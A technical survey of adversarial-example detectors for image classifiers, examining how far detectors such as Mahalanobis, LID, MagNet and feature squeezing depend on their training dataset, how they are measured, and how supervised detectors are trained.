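# Dataset-specific and dataset-agnostic adversarial detectors: retraining, cost and accuracy

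## What adversarial detectors do and what they learn from a dataset

An adversarial detector screens the inputs of a machine-learning classifier, called the protected classifier, to catch adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. The detector scores each input and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Most research on the subject concerns images, and many detectors have parts fitted to one particular collection of images, so they may do badly on images of another kind. Anyone who protects classifiers in several domains must therefore choose between building a dataset-specific detector for each domain, with parts fitted to that domain's data, and sharing one dataset-agnostic detector, whose trained parts stay the same across domains.

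### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda, which the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon. A radiology review, *Convolutional neural networks*, reprints both pictures with the network's confidence in each label, 57.7% for "panda" and 99.3% for "gibbon".

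The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make. It usually limits each colour value of each pixel separately. Ordinary image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8. A clean image x and its altered version x′ must satisfy ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where the left side is the largest change to any single value. The panda's ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. Some papers instead use the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with a typical budget of 0.5, so ε can be interpreted only when the distance measure is also given.

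Changes this small can work because there are so many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this for a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. With n input values and weights of average size m, changes of size ε that all push the total in the same direction shift it by εmn. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values and a 224×224 one has 150,528, so for equal average weights the same ε shifts the total 49 times as far. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. The same ε is therefore not necessarily an equal threat on two datasets.

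### Detecting an attack and resisting it

A robust classifier also classifies altered inputs correctly. The main way to build one is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. In experiments on handwritten digits by Goodfellow and colleagues, it cut a network's error on one kind of adversarial example from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data, meaning unattacked inputs. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the most robust model at ε = 8/255 correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked ones, while the best ordinary classifier correctly classifies 99.5% of clean images.

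A detector checks whether somebody has altered an image and leaves the protected classifier unchanged. The system can then refuse an altered image or send it to a person. Although the detector does not have to work out what the image really shows, Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection is, in one important sense, no easier than classifying altered images correctly.

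Suppose a detector and its classifier withstand every change up to ε, meaning that they classify the clean image correctly without flagging it, and either flag or correctly classify every altered version. Tramèr uses them to build a classifier that never flags anything and withstands every change up to ε/2. Given an image, the new classifier searches within a distance of ε/2 for a version that the detector does not flag, and returns the original classifier's label for that version. If the image was changed by at most ε/2, the search always succeeds, because the clean original is within range. Any version it finds is unflagged and within ε of the clean original, so its label is correct.

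The search is far too slow to produce a practical classifier, but the theorem can be used to check claims about detectors. If a detector withstands attacks on 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 16/255, then there is a classifier that withstands them on 90% at 8/255, well above the 75.28% on Bunzel's list. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors in this way and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. Such claims could in principle be true, because the implied classifiers may use far more computation than known ones, but Tramèr points to growing evidence that robust classification is limited more by data than by computing power.

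The theorem covers an attacker who may choose any change within the budget, including one that evades the detector. This includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the detector and tries to evade it as well as fool the classifier. Many papers test only against attackers who ignore the detector, and good results in those tests are compatible with Tramèr's proof. Tests described as "white-box" may not include adaptive attacks either, since the term often means only that the attacker knows the protected classifier.

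### From input to decision

Detectors measure very different things, but they follow much the same steps. A detector turns an input x into features, a list of numbers that describe the input. It then reduces the features to a single score s(x) and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold τ.

Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022), in *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, use the outputs of a small three-layer network as features and score each image by the average size of those outputs. They set the threshold so that 95% of a sample of 200 clean images score below it. The small network is an auxiliary network, meaning one the detector needs in addition to the classifier it protects. Other detectors take their features from the classifier's backbone, the part that extracts features before the final decision. *FeatureLens* (2025) computes 51 statistics of frequency, gradient, edge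 and texture from the image, without a deep network, and passes them to a small trained classifier.

A dataset can influence a detector at any of these steps. Designers may train the feature network on it, fit the scoring rule to it, or use its clean images to set the threshold. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), describes a common division into supervised detectors, whose training includes adversarial examples, and unsupervised ones, which learn from clean data only. Supervised detectors take more work in each new domain, because somebody has to run attacks there before training can start. That work is part of the design-time cost, which covers the data, computation and labour spent before the detector goes into use and again at each refit. The runtime cost is the computation, memory and delay that the detector adds for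 every input.

### Measuring a detector

Take an invented test with 2,000 clean images and 500 adversarial examples:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Adversarial examples | 410 | 90 | 500 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags, here 100/2,000 = 5%. The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that it flags, here 410/500 = 82%.

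Neither figure takes account of the protected classifier, which may get some of the missed examples right anyway. System robust accuracy includes these, because it is the share of attacked inputs that the system either flags or classifies correctly. If the classifier is right about 15 of the 90 missed examples, system robust accuracy is (410 + 15)/500 = 85%. A detector that flags everything would score 100%, so the figure should be reported with an FPR. Tramèr's definition prevents this by also requiring the system to classify the clean version correctly without flagging it. Moitra and colleagues report the complement of system robust accuracy, which they call "error". In one of their tests on CIFAR-100, adding the detector reduced error under an attack on a known classifier from 100% to 39%, so system robust accuracy rose from 0 to 61%. The share of clean images that the system accepted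 and classified correctly fell from 59% to 56%.

ROC-AUC compares detectors without a fixed threshold. It is the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random clean input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If three clean inputs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and three adversarial examples score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the adversarial example scores higher in 8 of the 9 pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.89.

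A detector can fail on a new dataset without any change in its ROC-AUC. If every score were 0.5 higher on the new dataset, the order of the scores would be the same, so the ROC-AUC would still be 0.89. But a threshold of 0.5, which used to flag one clean image in three, would now flag all clean images.

Papers also compute AUC differently. The AUC scores of Moitra and colleagues change with the threshold, which a ROC-AUC cannot do. Their best values, about 0.98, fit an average of the detection rate and the share of clean images that pass. A detector that flags every adversarial example and 5% of clean images would get 0.975 that way. The scores from Moitra and colleagues should therefore not be ranked with ordinary ROC-AUCs.

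### The attacks and datasets in the literature

A handful of attacks recur in nearly every evaluation:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, is a quick one-step attack that uses the classifier's gradients, the measure of how its error responds to each input value.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, is the stronger many-step relative of FGSM.
- C&W is a family of three attacks by Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, each built for a different distance measure.
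- Square, from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, uses the classifier's output scores and no gradients.
- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, is a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune.

Papers classify these attacks differently. Moitra and colleagues class AutoAttack as score-based, although two of its four attacks are versions of PGD and only Square is score-based by design. Detecting AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a detector trained on gradient attacks also catches gradient-free ones.

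The datasets differ in image size and in the number of classes the classifier must tell apart:

| Dataset | Content | Image size in pixels | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 32×32 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | Animals, plants, objects and scenes | 32×32 | 100 |
| SVHN | Digits from photographed house numbers | 32×32 | 10 |
| TinyImageNet | Reduced selection from ImageNet | 64×64 | 200 |
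| ImageNet | Photographs of objects and animals | Varies, often cropped to 224×224 | 1,000 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are similar, so moving from one to the other is a smaller change for a detector than moving to SVHN, a dataset of street numbers. The images a classifier receives can also differ in size from those in the dataset's files. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) shrinks the 96×96 photographs in the STL-10 dataset to 32×32 before any detector processes them.

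### Agnostic to what?

Many papers call their detector "agnostic" or "generalizable", which can mean that it works across different attacks, classifiers or datasets. Showing that a detector works across one of these does little to show that it works across the others.

An attack-agnostic detector catches attacks it wasn't trained on. In *Attack Agnostic Statistical Method for Adversarial Detection*, Saha and colleagues (2019) claim good results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST regardless of the attack. Their detector is still dataset-specific, because it compares an image's features with the distribution of features for its class and needs new distributions when the classes change.

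A classifier-agnostic detector does not depend on which classifier it protects. *FeatureLens* claims to be classifier-agnostic because it needs no access to a network's internals, but its own small classifier still learns from clean and adversarial images from some dataset. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) also avoids the need for labelled adversarial data by using CLIP, a general model of images and text. The term "classifier-agnostic" in its title refers only to classifiers, so its independence from the dataset must be tested separately.

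Vashagh and Razavi-Far study how to keep a detector that depends on the backbone when a new backbone replaces the old one. They report results on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN, but each experiment changes only the backbone and keeps the dataset fixed, so the results do not test transfer between datasets.

A test of whether a detector is dataset-agnostic has to use different datasets for training and testing. In *DAMAD*, Agarwal, Goswami and colleagues (2022) claim that a single detector is agnostic to attack, classifier and dataset. They test it across attacks, architectures and six databases, including ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Separate tests like these are the right form of evidence, but a detector that passes each one may still fail when the attack, classifier and dataset all change together, as they may in a new domain.

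### Four degrees of adaptation

Even "works on a new dataset" covers very different amounts of work:

| Degree | What changes in the detector | What it needs from the new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | Nothing | Nothing |
| Recalibration | The threshold | Clean data |
| Refitting | Some or all of the fitted parts | Clean data |
| Retraining | The detector, trained again | Clean data and newly generated adversarial examples |

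Moitra and colleagues describe their detector as transferable across datasets. They train it on TinyImageNet, keep the network unchanged on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and reset the threshold with 200 clean images from each. This is recalibration rather than direct transfer, and it takes little work beyond collecting the clean images. The per-class distributions of Saha and colleagues would need at least refitting for a new dataset. Applying the adaptation step in *GraphRectify* to a new dataset would count as partial retraining, because it keeps most of the detector frozen but trains the rest on new PGD examples.

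Strictly speaking, a dataset-agnostic detector needs no more than the first two degrees, and anyone describing one should report whether its threshold changed. A method that has to be refit or retrained for each dataset can be excellent and widely applicable, but only the procedure carries over, and each new domain requires more data, training and checking. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows how easily the two can be confused. Its detectors are trained on PGD examples and tested on C&W, AutoAttack and other attacks without retraining, with results on three datasets. However, each dataset has its own training, validation and test images, split 70%, 15% and 15%. The experiment therefore supports the method on three datasets but doesn't show how a detector trained on one would perform on the other two.

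## Finding which parts of a detector depend on its dataset

One can judge how much of a detector could be reused on another dataset by listing everything it needs besides the input itself and identifying which data determined each item. Published algorithms often begin with such a list. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) lists the test image, a set of means and covariance matrices, the weights of a small classifier, and a noise size. Everything except the test image was set beforehand using a particular dataset. The experimental settings can show further dependencies, since researchers often tune a filter size or a number of neighbours separately for each dataset.

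### The four parts to check

A dataset can bind a detector through any of four parts:

- **Features.** Many detectors read the internal outputs of the protected classifier. A classifier trained on other images, with other classes, produces different outputs, and often a different number of them.
- **The model of clean inputs.** This may be a set of averages, a sample of reference images or the weights of a network. It describes what is normal in one dataset, so ordinary images from elsewhere can look abnormal.
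- **Adversarial examples used in training.** An attack computes them from particular images and a particular classifier. They also tie the detector to the attack that produced them.
- **The threshold.** It depends on the scores of clean images, which can shift from one dataset to the next.

Using a classifier's features may add no work when a detector moves to a new domain, because the domain needs its own classifier anyway. It adds a lot of work if other parts of the detector were fitted to the old classifier's features, since these have to be fitted again.

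### Networks trained to recognise attacks

A supervised auxiliary network learns to separate clean inputs from adversarial examples. In Metzen and colleagues' (2017) design, as described by Aldahdooh and colleagues, the network reads the outputs of one layer of the protected classifier, and the training procedure generates new adversarial examples as it runs. All four parts depend on the dataset. If a new classifier replaces the old one, an output that responded to fur might now respond to a curved pen stroke, and the auxiliary network's weights no longer match the outputs it reads.

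Gong and colleagues (2017) instead train a separate network directly on images. This network does not need the classifier's internal outputs, but it still learns its filters from the clean and attacked images of one dataset. Some of the differences it learns may be real signs of an attack, while others may hold only for that kind of picture. Good results on the original dataset cannot distinguish between the two.

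### Distance and density in feature space

Lee and colleagues measure how far an input's features lie from those of the classifier's known classes. For every class c they compute the mean μ_c of the features of its training images, and for all classes together a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an input with features f(x) is

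d²_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The matrix gives more weight to a shift in a direction where clean images vary little. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, a shift of 1 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first feature and 100 in the second.

The detector finds the nearest class, nudges the image towards it and measures the distance again. It does this at several layers of the classifier and combines the results with a logistic regression, which gives each layer a weight. Computing the means and covariances requires only clean data, but training the weights requires both clean images and adversarial examples. Adapting the detector to a new dataset therefore requires attacks on that dataset as well as clean data.

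The ten class means fitted on CIFAR-10 don't correspond to the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. If the old classifier still supplies the features, the detector can measure how far a picture of a tulip lies from the means for "frog", "truck" and the other eight classes, but the distance will often be large even if nobody has attacked the picture. Lee and colleagues use the same distance to recognise images from outside the training data, so a large distance for a tulip is the intended result. If a new CIFAR-100 classifier supplies the features, the old means are meaningless because they are positions in another network's feature space.

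Refitting the detector for CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 also means estimating statistics for more classes from fewer images per class, since CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and CIFAR-100 has 500. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that the classes share one covariance matrix because each class usually has too few examples to estimate its own. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 512 features just before its final layer. A covariance matrix estimated from 500 images cannot have full rank in 512 dimensions, so it lacks the inverse that the detector's formula needs. Pooling the classes avoids this problem but assumes that every class varies in the same way.

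Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, replaces class means with the distances from an input to its nearest neighbours in a reference sample. Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, a master's thesis from Leiden University, gives the usual estimate:

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ log(r_i / r_k) ]⁻¹,

where r_i is the distance to the i-th nearest of k neighbours and the sum runs over all k. With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is 1.7. With neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, it is 8.5. A high value means that the neighbours are all about equally far away, which tends to happen when an attack pushes an input away from the region that clean images occupy.

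A clean input can also get a high LID when it comes from another dataset. A point far from a group is nearly the same distance from all its members, so a clean street number measured against a sample of CIFAR-10 photographs may get a high LID. Replacing the reference sample helps, but the detector's regression was trained on the LID values of clean images and adversarial examples, and these values also change with the dataset. The choice of k, the number of neighbours, depends on the data too. Aldahdooh and colleagues used 20 for SVHN and MNIST (handwritten digits) and 30 for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

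### Reconstruction error

MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses autoencoders, networks that compress or filter an image and then reconstruct it. It trains them only on clean images and flags an input when the reconstruction differs too much from the original. This assumes that an autoencoder reconstructs images like its training images well and perturbations badly. MagNet can also compare the classifier's predictions for the original and the reconstruction.

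MNIST contains only pale strokes on a dark background, so an autoencoder trained on it is likely to reproduce CIFAR-10 photographs badly, whether or not anyone has attacked them. The photographs must also be converted to greyscale and shrunk to 28×28 pixels before the network can process them. With the old threshold, MagNet would flag nearly everything. A new threshold would lower the false positive rate but would not improve the reproductions, and their large error could still hide the much smaller effect of the perturbation.

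An autoencoder that hardly compresses its input may come close to copying it, so it could reproduce photographs fairly well even after training on digits. But it would then copy much of the perturbation too.

### Disagreement between predictions

Feature squeezing, by Xu, Evans and Qi, has no network of its own to train. It simplifies the image, for instance by reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing it, and runs the protected classifier on the original and simplified versions. It then adds up the absolute changes in the class probabilities and flags the image if the total is large. If the probabilities for "cat" and "dog" go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.85 and 0.15, the total is only 0.1, but if they go to 0.3 and 0.7, the total is 1.2 and the detector flags the image.

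The detector depends on its dataset mainly through the choice of simplification. In their tests, Aldahdooh and colleagues reduced MNIST images to one bit per pixel, making every pixel black or white. If an attacker changes a pure black or white pixel by 80 out of 255, rounding restores the original value. The same step would leave a colour photograph with only eight colours, which would often change the classifier's prediction even on clean photographs. For the colour datasets they therefore kept five bits per colour, or 32 levels about 8 apart. A change of 16 moves a value by about two levels, so rounding does not remove it. The smoothing filters may still remove some of the change, but colour reduction is much less effective here than on MNIST.

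The audit gives the following result for a move to a new dataset with its own classifier:

| Detector | Features | Model of clean inputs | Adversarial examples in training | Threshold | Least work on a new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised auxiliary network | Outputs of a classifier layer, or learned from images | Contained in the network's weights | Yes | Cut-off on the network's output | Retraining |
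| Mahalanobis distance | Outputs of several classifier layers | Class means and shared covariance at each layer | Yes, for the layer weights | Cut-off on the combined score | Retraining; refitting if only one layer is used |
| LID | Outputs of several classifier layers | Distances within a sample of images | Yes, for the layer weights | Cut-off on the combined score | Retraining |
| MagNet | Image values, sometimes also predictions | Autoencoder weights | No | Set on clean images | Refitting |
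| Feature squeezing | Classifier's predictions | None fitted, but settings chosen to suit the images | No | Set on clean images | Recalibration, if the settings suit the new images |

### When rebuilding is not enough

Doing all this work again does not guarantee the old accuracy. Aldahdooh and colleagues built seven detectors separately for each of four datasets, and an eighth for all but TinyImageNet, where it was too costly to train. They tested them against attackers who knew the classifier but not the detector. The table gives average detection rates for four of the detectors, with the false positive rate in brackets:

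| Detector | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | 79% (0.2%) | 40% (0.5%) | 10% (0.8%) | 1% (0.9%) |
| Feature squeezing | 95% (5.3%) | 35% (5.1%) | 44% (5.1%) | 29% (5.3%) |
| LID | 76% (1.2%) | 59% (10.8%) | 67% (10.0%) | 46% (8.1%) |
| NIC | 99.8% (10.1%) | 86% (10.0%) | 79% (10.1%) | 100% (10.1%) |

Part of the difference comes from the attacks. The budgets on MNIST were mostly between 32/255 and 80/255, compared with 8/255 or 16/255 on the other datasets, and larger changes are usually easier to detect. MagNet caught every successful FGSM example on CIFAR-10 when the budget rose to 32/255, as it did on MNIST.

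But detection rates still differ between datasets when the attack and the budget are the same. Against PGD at 16/255, MagNet detected 93% of successful attacks on SVHN and under 1% on both CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Aldahdooh and colleagues explain that perturbations on the latter two produce reconstruction errors about as small as those of clean images. They also aimed for a false positive rate of 5% but got less than 1%, so a looser threshold would have caught more attacks. The figures leave out MagNet's second defence, which cleans up images before classification.

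LID's average on TinyImageNet combines very different results across attacks. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained the detector separately for each attack. It caught 98% of PGD examples at 16/255, but for five of the 17 attacks it flagged no inputs, clean or adversarial.

NIC, which models the outputs of each classifier layer on clean data, is an exception to the general decline. It detected every attack on TinyImageNet. This may be partly because the classifier it protected there was a large network pretrained on ImageNet, while the classifiers for the other three datasets were small. NIC also flagged about one clean image in ten, and Aldahdooh and colleagues cite a false positive rate of 14.6% for it on the full ImageNet.

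The performance of DetectX (Moitra and Panda, 2021) falls steeply even across more closely related datasets. DetectX modifies layers of the classifier so that clean and adversarial inputs produce different electrical currents in the chip that runs it. In the comparison by Moitra and colleagues, its ROC-AUC against PGD at 4/255 is 0.88 on CIFAR-10, 0.64 on CIFAR-100 and 0.56 on TinyImageNet, which is barely better than chance. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size, so image size cannot explain the drop between them. The larger number of classes and the different classifier they require are more likely causes, though the comparison does not test them separately.

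The pattern is different for stronger attacks. Against PGD at 16/255, DetectX scores 0.895 on CIFAR-10, 0.99 on CIFAR-100 and 0.65 on TinyImageNet. A single test on CIFAR-100 could therefore make DetectX look excellent or poor, depending on the perturbation budget. Moitra and colleagues' detector scores between 0.97 and 0.98 against PGD on all three datasets at both budgets. Their AUC is not an ordinary ROC-AUC, so how much their detector outperforms DetectX is uncertain, but its consistent scores suggest that detectors don't have to do worse on harder datasets.

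### The Leiden student–teacher detector

A more recent comparison comes from Rojas, whose detector adapts a method for finding defects in manufactured goods. The "teacher" is a ResNet-18 with the same weights as the protected classifier, and ten smaller "student" networks learn to reproduce its features on clean images. The detector's score rises when the students reproduce those features badly or their outputs differ from one another. Training needs no adversarial examples, although Rojas used some, made with FGSM, to choose the best version of the students, a step he considers optional. An audit should check for such uses, because a detector described as needing only clean data may still have relied on attacks during development.

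He trained new students for each dataset and adjusted their design, so that each student looked at patches of 7×7 pixels on MNIST and SVHN, 17×17 on CIFAR-10 and 65×65 on ImageNet. He measured accuracy by a partial AUC. A ROC curve plots the detection rate against the FPR for every possible threshold, and the partial AUC is the area under the part of the curve where the FPR is at most 20%. Perfect detection gives 0.2 and chance gives 0.02. These are the results for PGD at 8/255:

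| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student–teacher | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.087 | 0.023 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.200 | 0.157 | 0.167 | 0.154 |
| LID | 0.137 | 0.067 | 0.070 | 0.054 |
| Classifier accuracy under attack | 99.1% | 3.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The student–teacher detector's performance ranges from perfect to almost useless. Its perfect score on MNIST is less impressive than it looks, because the attack hardly harmed the classifier there. On ImageNet, where the attack always succeeded, the detector was still weak at a perturbation size of 32/255 and recovered only at 64/255.

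Rojas suggests that the students have the harder task because they must imitate the whole computation from image to features, which becomes more difficult as the images become more varied. The Mahalanobis detector models only the features, whose complexity may increase less. This explanation fits the results, but others are possible. Rojas trained the ImageNet version only once and the others five times, and did not search for a better student design. Larger students might narrow the gap.

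The Mahalanobis detector's advantage on hard datasets disappears under adaptive attacks. Rojas set every detector to a 10% false positive rate and tested it against an attacker who knew the detector and could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, about 25/255. On SVHN, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time against the student–teacher detector and nearly always against the others. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, its success rate was very high against all of them.

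### Could attacks leave the same trace everywhere?

An opposing hypothesis is that perturbations leave traces that don't depend on what an image shows. FGSM makes this somewhat plausible, because it moves almost every colour value up or down by exactly ε in any image, and only the directions depend on the image and the classifier. A detector might learn to recognise this fine-grained pattern on one dataset and then find it on any other. If so, most of the dependences in the audit table would result from how researchers have built detectors, and better designs could avoid them.

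Among the studies above, Moitra and colleagues give the best support for this, since their detector moved from TinyImageNet to the CIFAR datasets with only a new threshold. But its results on CIFAR-100 suggest that it detects something broader than attacks. It scored 0.98 on images with random Gaussian noise, as high as on FGSM, but only 0.5, which is chance, against FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that will fool the classifier. The part of the detector that transfers may therefore be its sensitivity to added noise, and it could flag a grainy but unaltered photograph. All three datasets also consist of small photographs, so these results don't show whether the detector would work on scans or digits.

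Other results are less favourable. In *Domain Generalization and Feature Fusion for Cross-domain Imperceptible Adversarial Attack Detection*, Li, Angelov and Suri report that existing detectors trained on three photograph datasets caught only 55–67% of FGSM and PGD attacks on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons, toys and other depictions of ImageNet objects. These rates are hard to interpret without an FPR. Aldahdooh and colleagues also tested a detector that uses 18 statistics of the image and ignores the classifier's features, training it separately on each dataset. Against PGD at 16/255, it detected nearly 100% of successful attacks on SVHN, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on TinyImageNet, with FPRs of 0.5%, 6.6% and 22% respectively. They attribute the false alarms on TinyImageNet to noise in its clean images. Even if an attack left the same trace on every dataset, the trace would be harder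 to find in noisy images, and the detector would still need information about what clean images look like.

A convincing test would train a detector on photographs, freeze every trained part, and apply it to very different images, such as digits or medical scans. The attack, the budget, the image size and the file processing should stay the same, because resizing and compression can erase or create fine grain. The test should also include random noise of the same size as the perturbations, to show whether the detector can tell an attack from a noisy picture. An ROC-AUC close to that of a detector trained on the new images would strongly support the hypothesis. If the ROC-AUC fell towards 0.5 while a detector of the same design trained on the new images still detected the attacks, then what the frozen detector had learned to recognise would depend on the content of the photographs.

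## Training a detector for one dataset

Developers can train a detector for a single dataset either with adversarial examples (supervised training) or on clean images alone. Supervised detectors often miss attacks that differ from those in their training data. Detectors trained only on clean images don't depend on the choice of training attacks, but developers still need some adversarial examples to test them.

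### Supervised training

The classic supervised procedure comes from Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*. It has five steps:

1. Train the classifier on clean images as usual, then freeze its weights.
2. Attack every training image. The originals, labelled 0, and the attacked versions, labelled 1, form a balanced dataset twice the size of the old one.
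3. Attach a small convolutional network to an intermediate layer of the classifier. Its output, p, is the estimated probability that the input is adversarial.
4. Train only the small network. The loss is −log p for an attacked image and −log(1 − p) for a clean one, so a p of 0.9 on an attacked image costs 0.11 and a p of 0.1 costs 2.3.
5. Compare versions of the detector on images kept out of training.

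Freezing the classifier preserves its accuracy on clean images. It also keeps the adversarial examples valid, since an attack computed for one set of weights may not fool the classifier after the weights change.

On CIFAR-10, Metzen and colleagues trained with 45,000 images and kept 5,000 for validation. They attacked the classifier with FGSM, with an iterative version that repeats FGSM in small steps, and with DeepFool, which pushes an image across the nearest boundary between two classes. FGSM and the usual form of the iterative attack changed each colour value by at most 4 out of 255. The detectors were over 80% accurate against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and over 90% against those that cut it below 10%.

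These figures come from test sets with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, where random guessing would be 50% accurate. An accuracy of 90% could mean that the detector flags one clean image in ten, which may be too many for a system that rarely faces an attack. Validation results should include separate false positive and detection rates.

### Choosing the layer

The best layer depends on the attack. Against FGSM and the iterative attacks, Metzen and colleagues got the best results from a middle layer, where the classifier had extracted fairly abstract features but still kept the full spatial resolution. A later layer worked best against DeepFool. Developers can train detectors at several layers and compare them on validation images. A badly chosen layer may make a detector inaccurate against one family of attacks but accurate against the rest.

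Another option is an ensemble with a separate binary detector for each intermediate layer, which *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) describes. The ensemble's average accuracy across four attacks was 92.74% on one dataset and 90.53% on another. This approach removes the need to choose a layer, but it requires training more networks, and they still learn from particular attacks.

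Poor validation results can come from failed training rather than from the wrong layer or an undetectable attack. Metzen and colleagues also tested detectors on ten ImageNet classes, with 10,000 training images. One detector, trained on an iterative attack with an ℓ2 budget of 400 (on the 0–255 colour scale), did no better than chance. Another, trained on the same attack with a budget of 1,200, recognised the weaker examples with 78% accuracy, so the perturbations were detectable and the first detector's training had failed. Accuracy on the training images helps to diagnose such cases. If it is also near 50%, the network has not learned the task, and a larger budget or different training settings may help. If it is high while validation accuracy is low, the network has overfitted.

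### Dependence on the training attack

The ImageNet tests also show how much the training attack matters. The table gives each detector's accuracy, in per cent, on images it had not seen:

| Training attack | FGSM | Iterative (ℓ∞) | Iterative (ℓ2) | DeepFool (ℓ2) | DeepFool (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89 | 84 | 66 | 61 | 80 |
| Iterative (ℓ∞) | 88 | 87 | 74 | 66 | 83 |
| Iterative (ℓ2) | 63 | 61 | 90 | 78 | 69 |
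| DeepFool (ℓ2) | 84 | 81 | 88 | 85 | 83 |
| DeepFool (ℓ∞) | 89 | 89 | 87 | 81 | 91 |

A detector trained on FGSM looks good when validated only on FGSM, but its accuracy against the ℓ2 version of DeepFool is 61%. Training on either version of DeepFool gives at least 81% accuracy against every attack in the table.

DeepFool is not always the best training attack, so the choice has to be tested again on each dataset. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on DeepFool did badly against the other attacks, while those trained on iterative attacks did fairly well against DeepFool.

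On both datasets, detectors trained on small perturbations generally recognised larger ones, but detectors trained on large perturbations often missed small ones. This favours training with the smallest perturbation budget that still fools the classifier often enough to be a concern. The failed detector with the budget of 400 shows the risk of setting it too low.

Later detectors also perform worse on attacks missing from their training data. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors trained with and without the test attack. On ImageNet, LID's ROC-AUC against PGD fell from 0.98 to 0.53, barely above chance, when PGD was left out of training. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the test attack lowered the ROC-AUC of LNG, which compares an input with a graph of its neighbours, from 0.91 to 0.63. A validation set therefore needs at least one attack not used in training.

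The attacker may also take the detector into account. Metzen and colleagues tested an attack that tries to increase

(1 − σ) · J_cls + σ · J_det,

where J_cls is the classifier's loss, J_det is the detector's loss for an input labelled adversarial, and σ sets the balance between fooling the classifier and evading the detector. On CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 1 out of 255 and σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the ordinary detector's accuracy fell almost to chance while the classifier was right less than 30% of the time.

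They then trained a detector on such attacks, creating new examples for every batch with a random σ. Its accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ they tried. The attacks must run throughout training, because the examples have to be updated as the detector changes. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a variant that trains the detector only on examples that target the classifier. This is simpler, but it doesn't train the detector against attempts to evade it.

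### Training on several attacks

One remedy is to train the detector on several attacks, but similar attacks add computation without much variety. *AED-PADA* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces a way to choose a varied set.

They begin by running ten attacks on the training images and training an encoder to recognise which attack produced each example. The encoder learns to give similar features to examples from the same attack and different features to examples from different attacks. A clustering algorithm then groups attacks with similar features. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 classifier, it found three groups:

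- FGSM, PGD, DIM, MI-FGSM and SI-NI-FGSM
- BIM (the iterative version of FGSM), ILA and YA-ILA
- C&W and DeepFool

The method scores every combination of one attack from each group. The score is the total spread of the features within each chosen attack, divided by the difference between the chosen attacks combined and all ten attacks. A high score means that a few attacks cover much of the range. Here the best combination was DIM, BIM and C&W.

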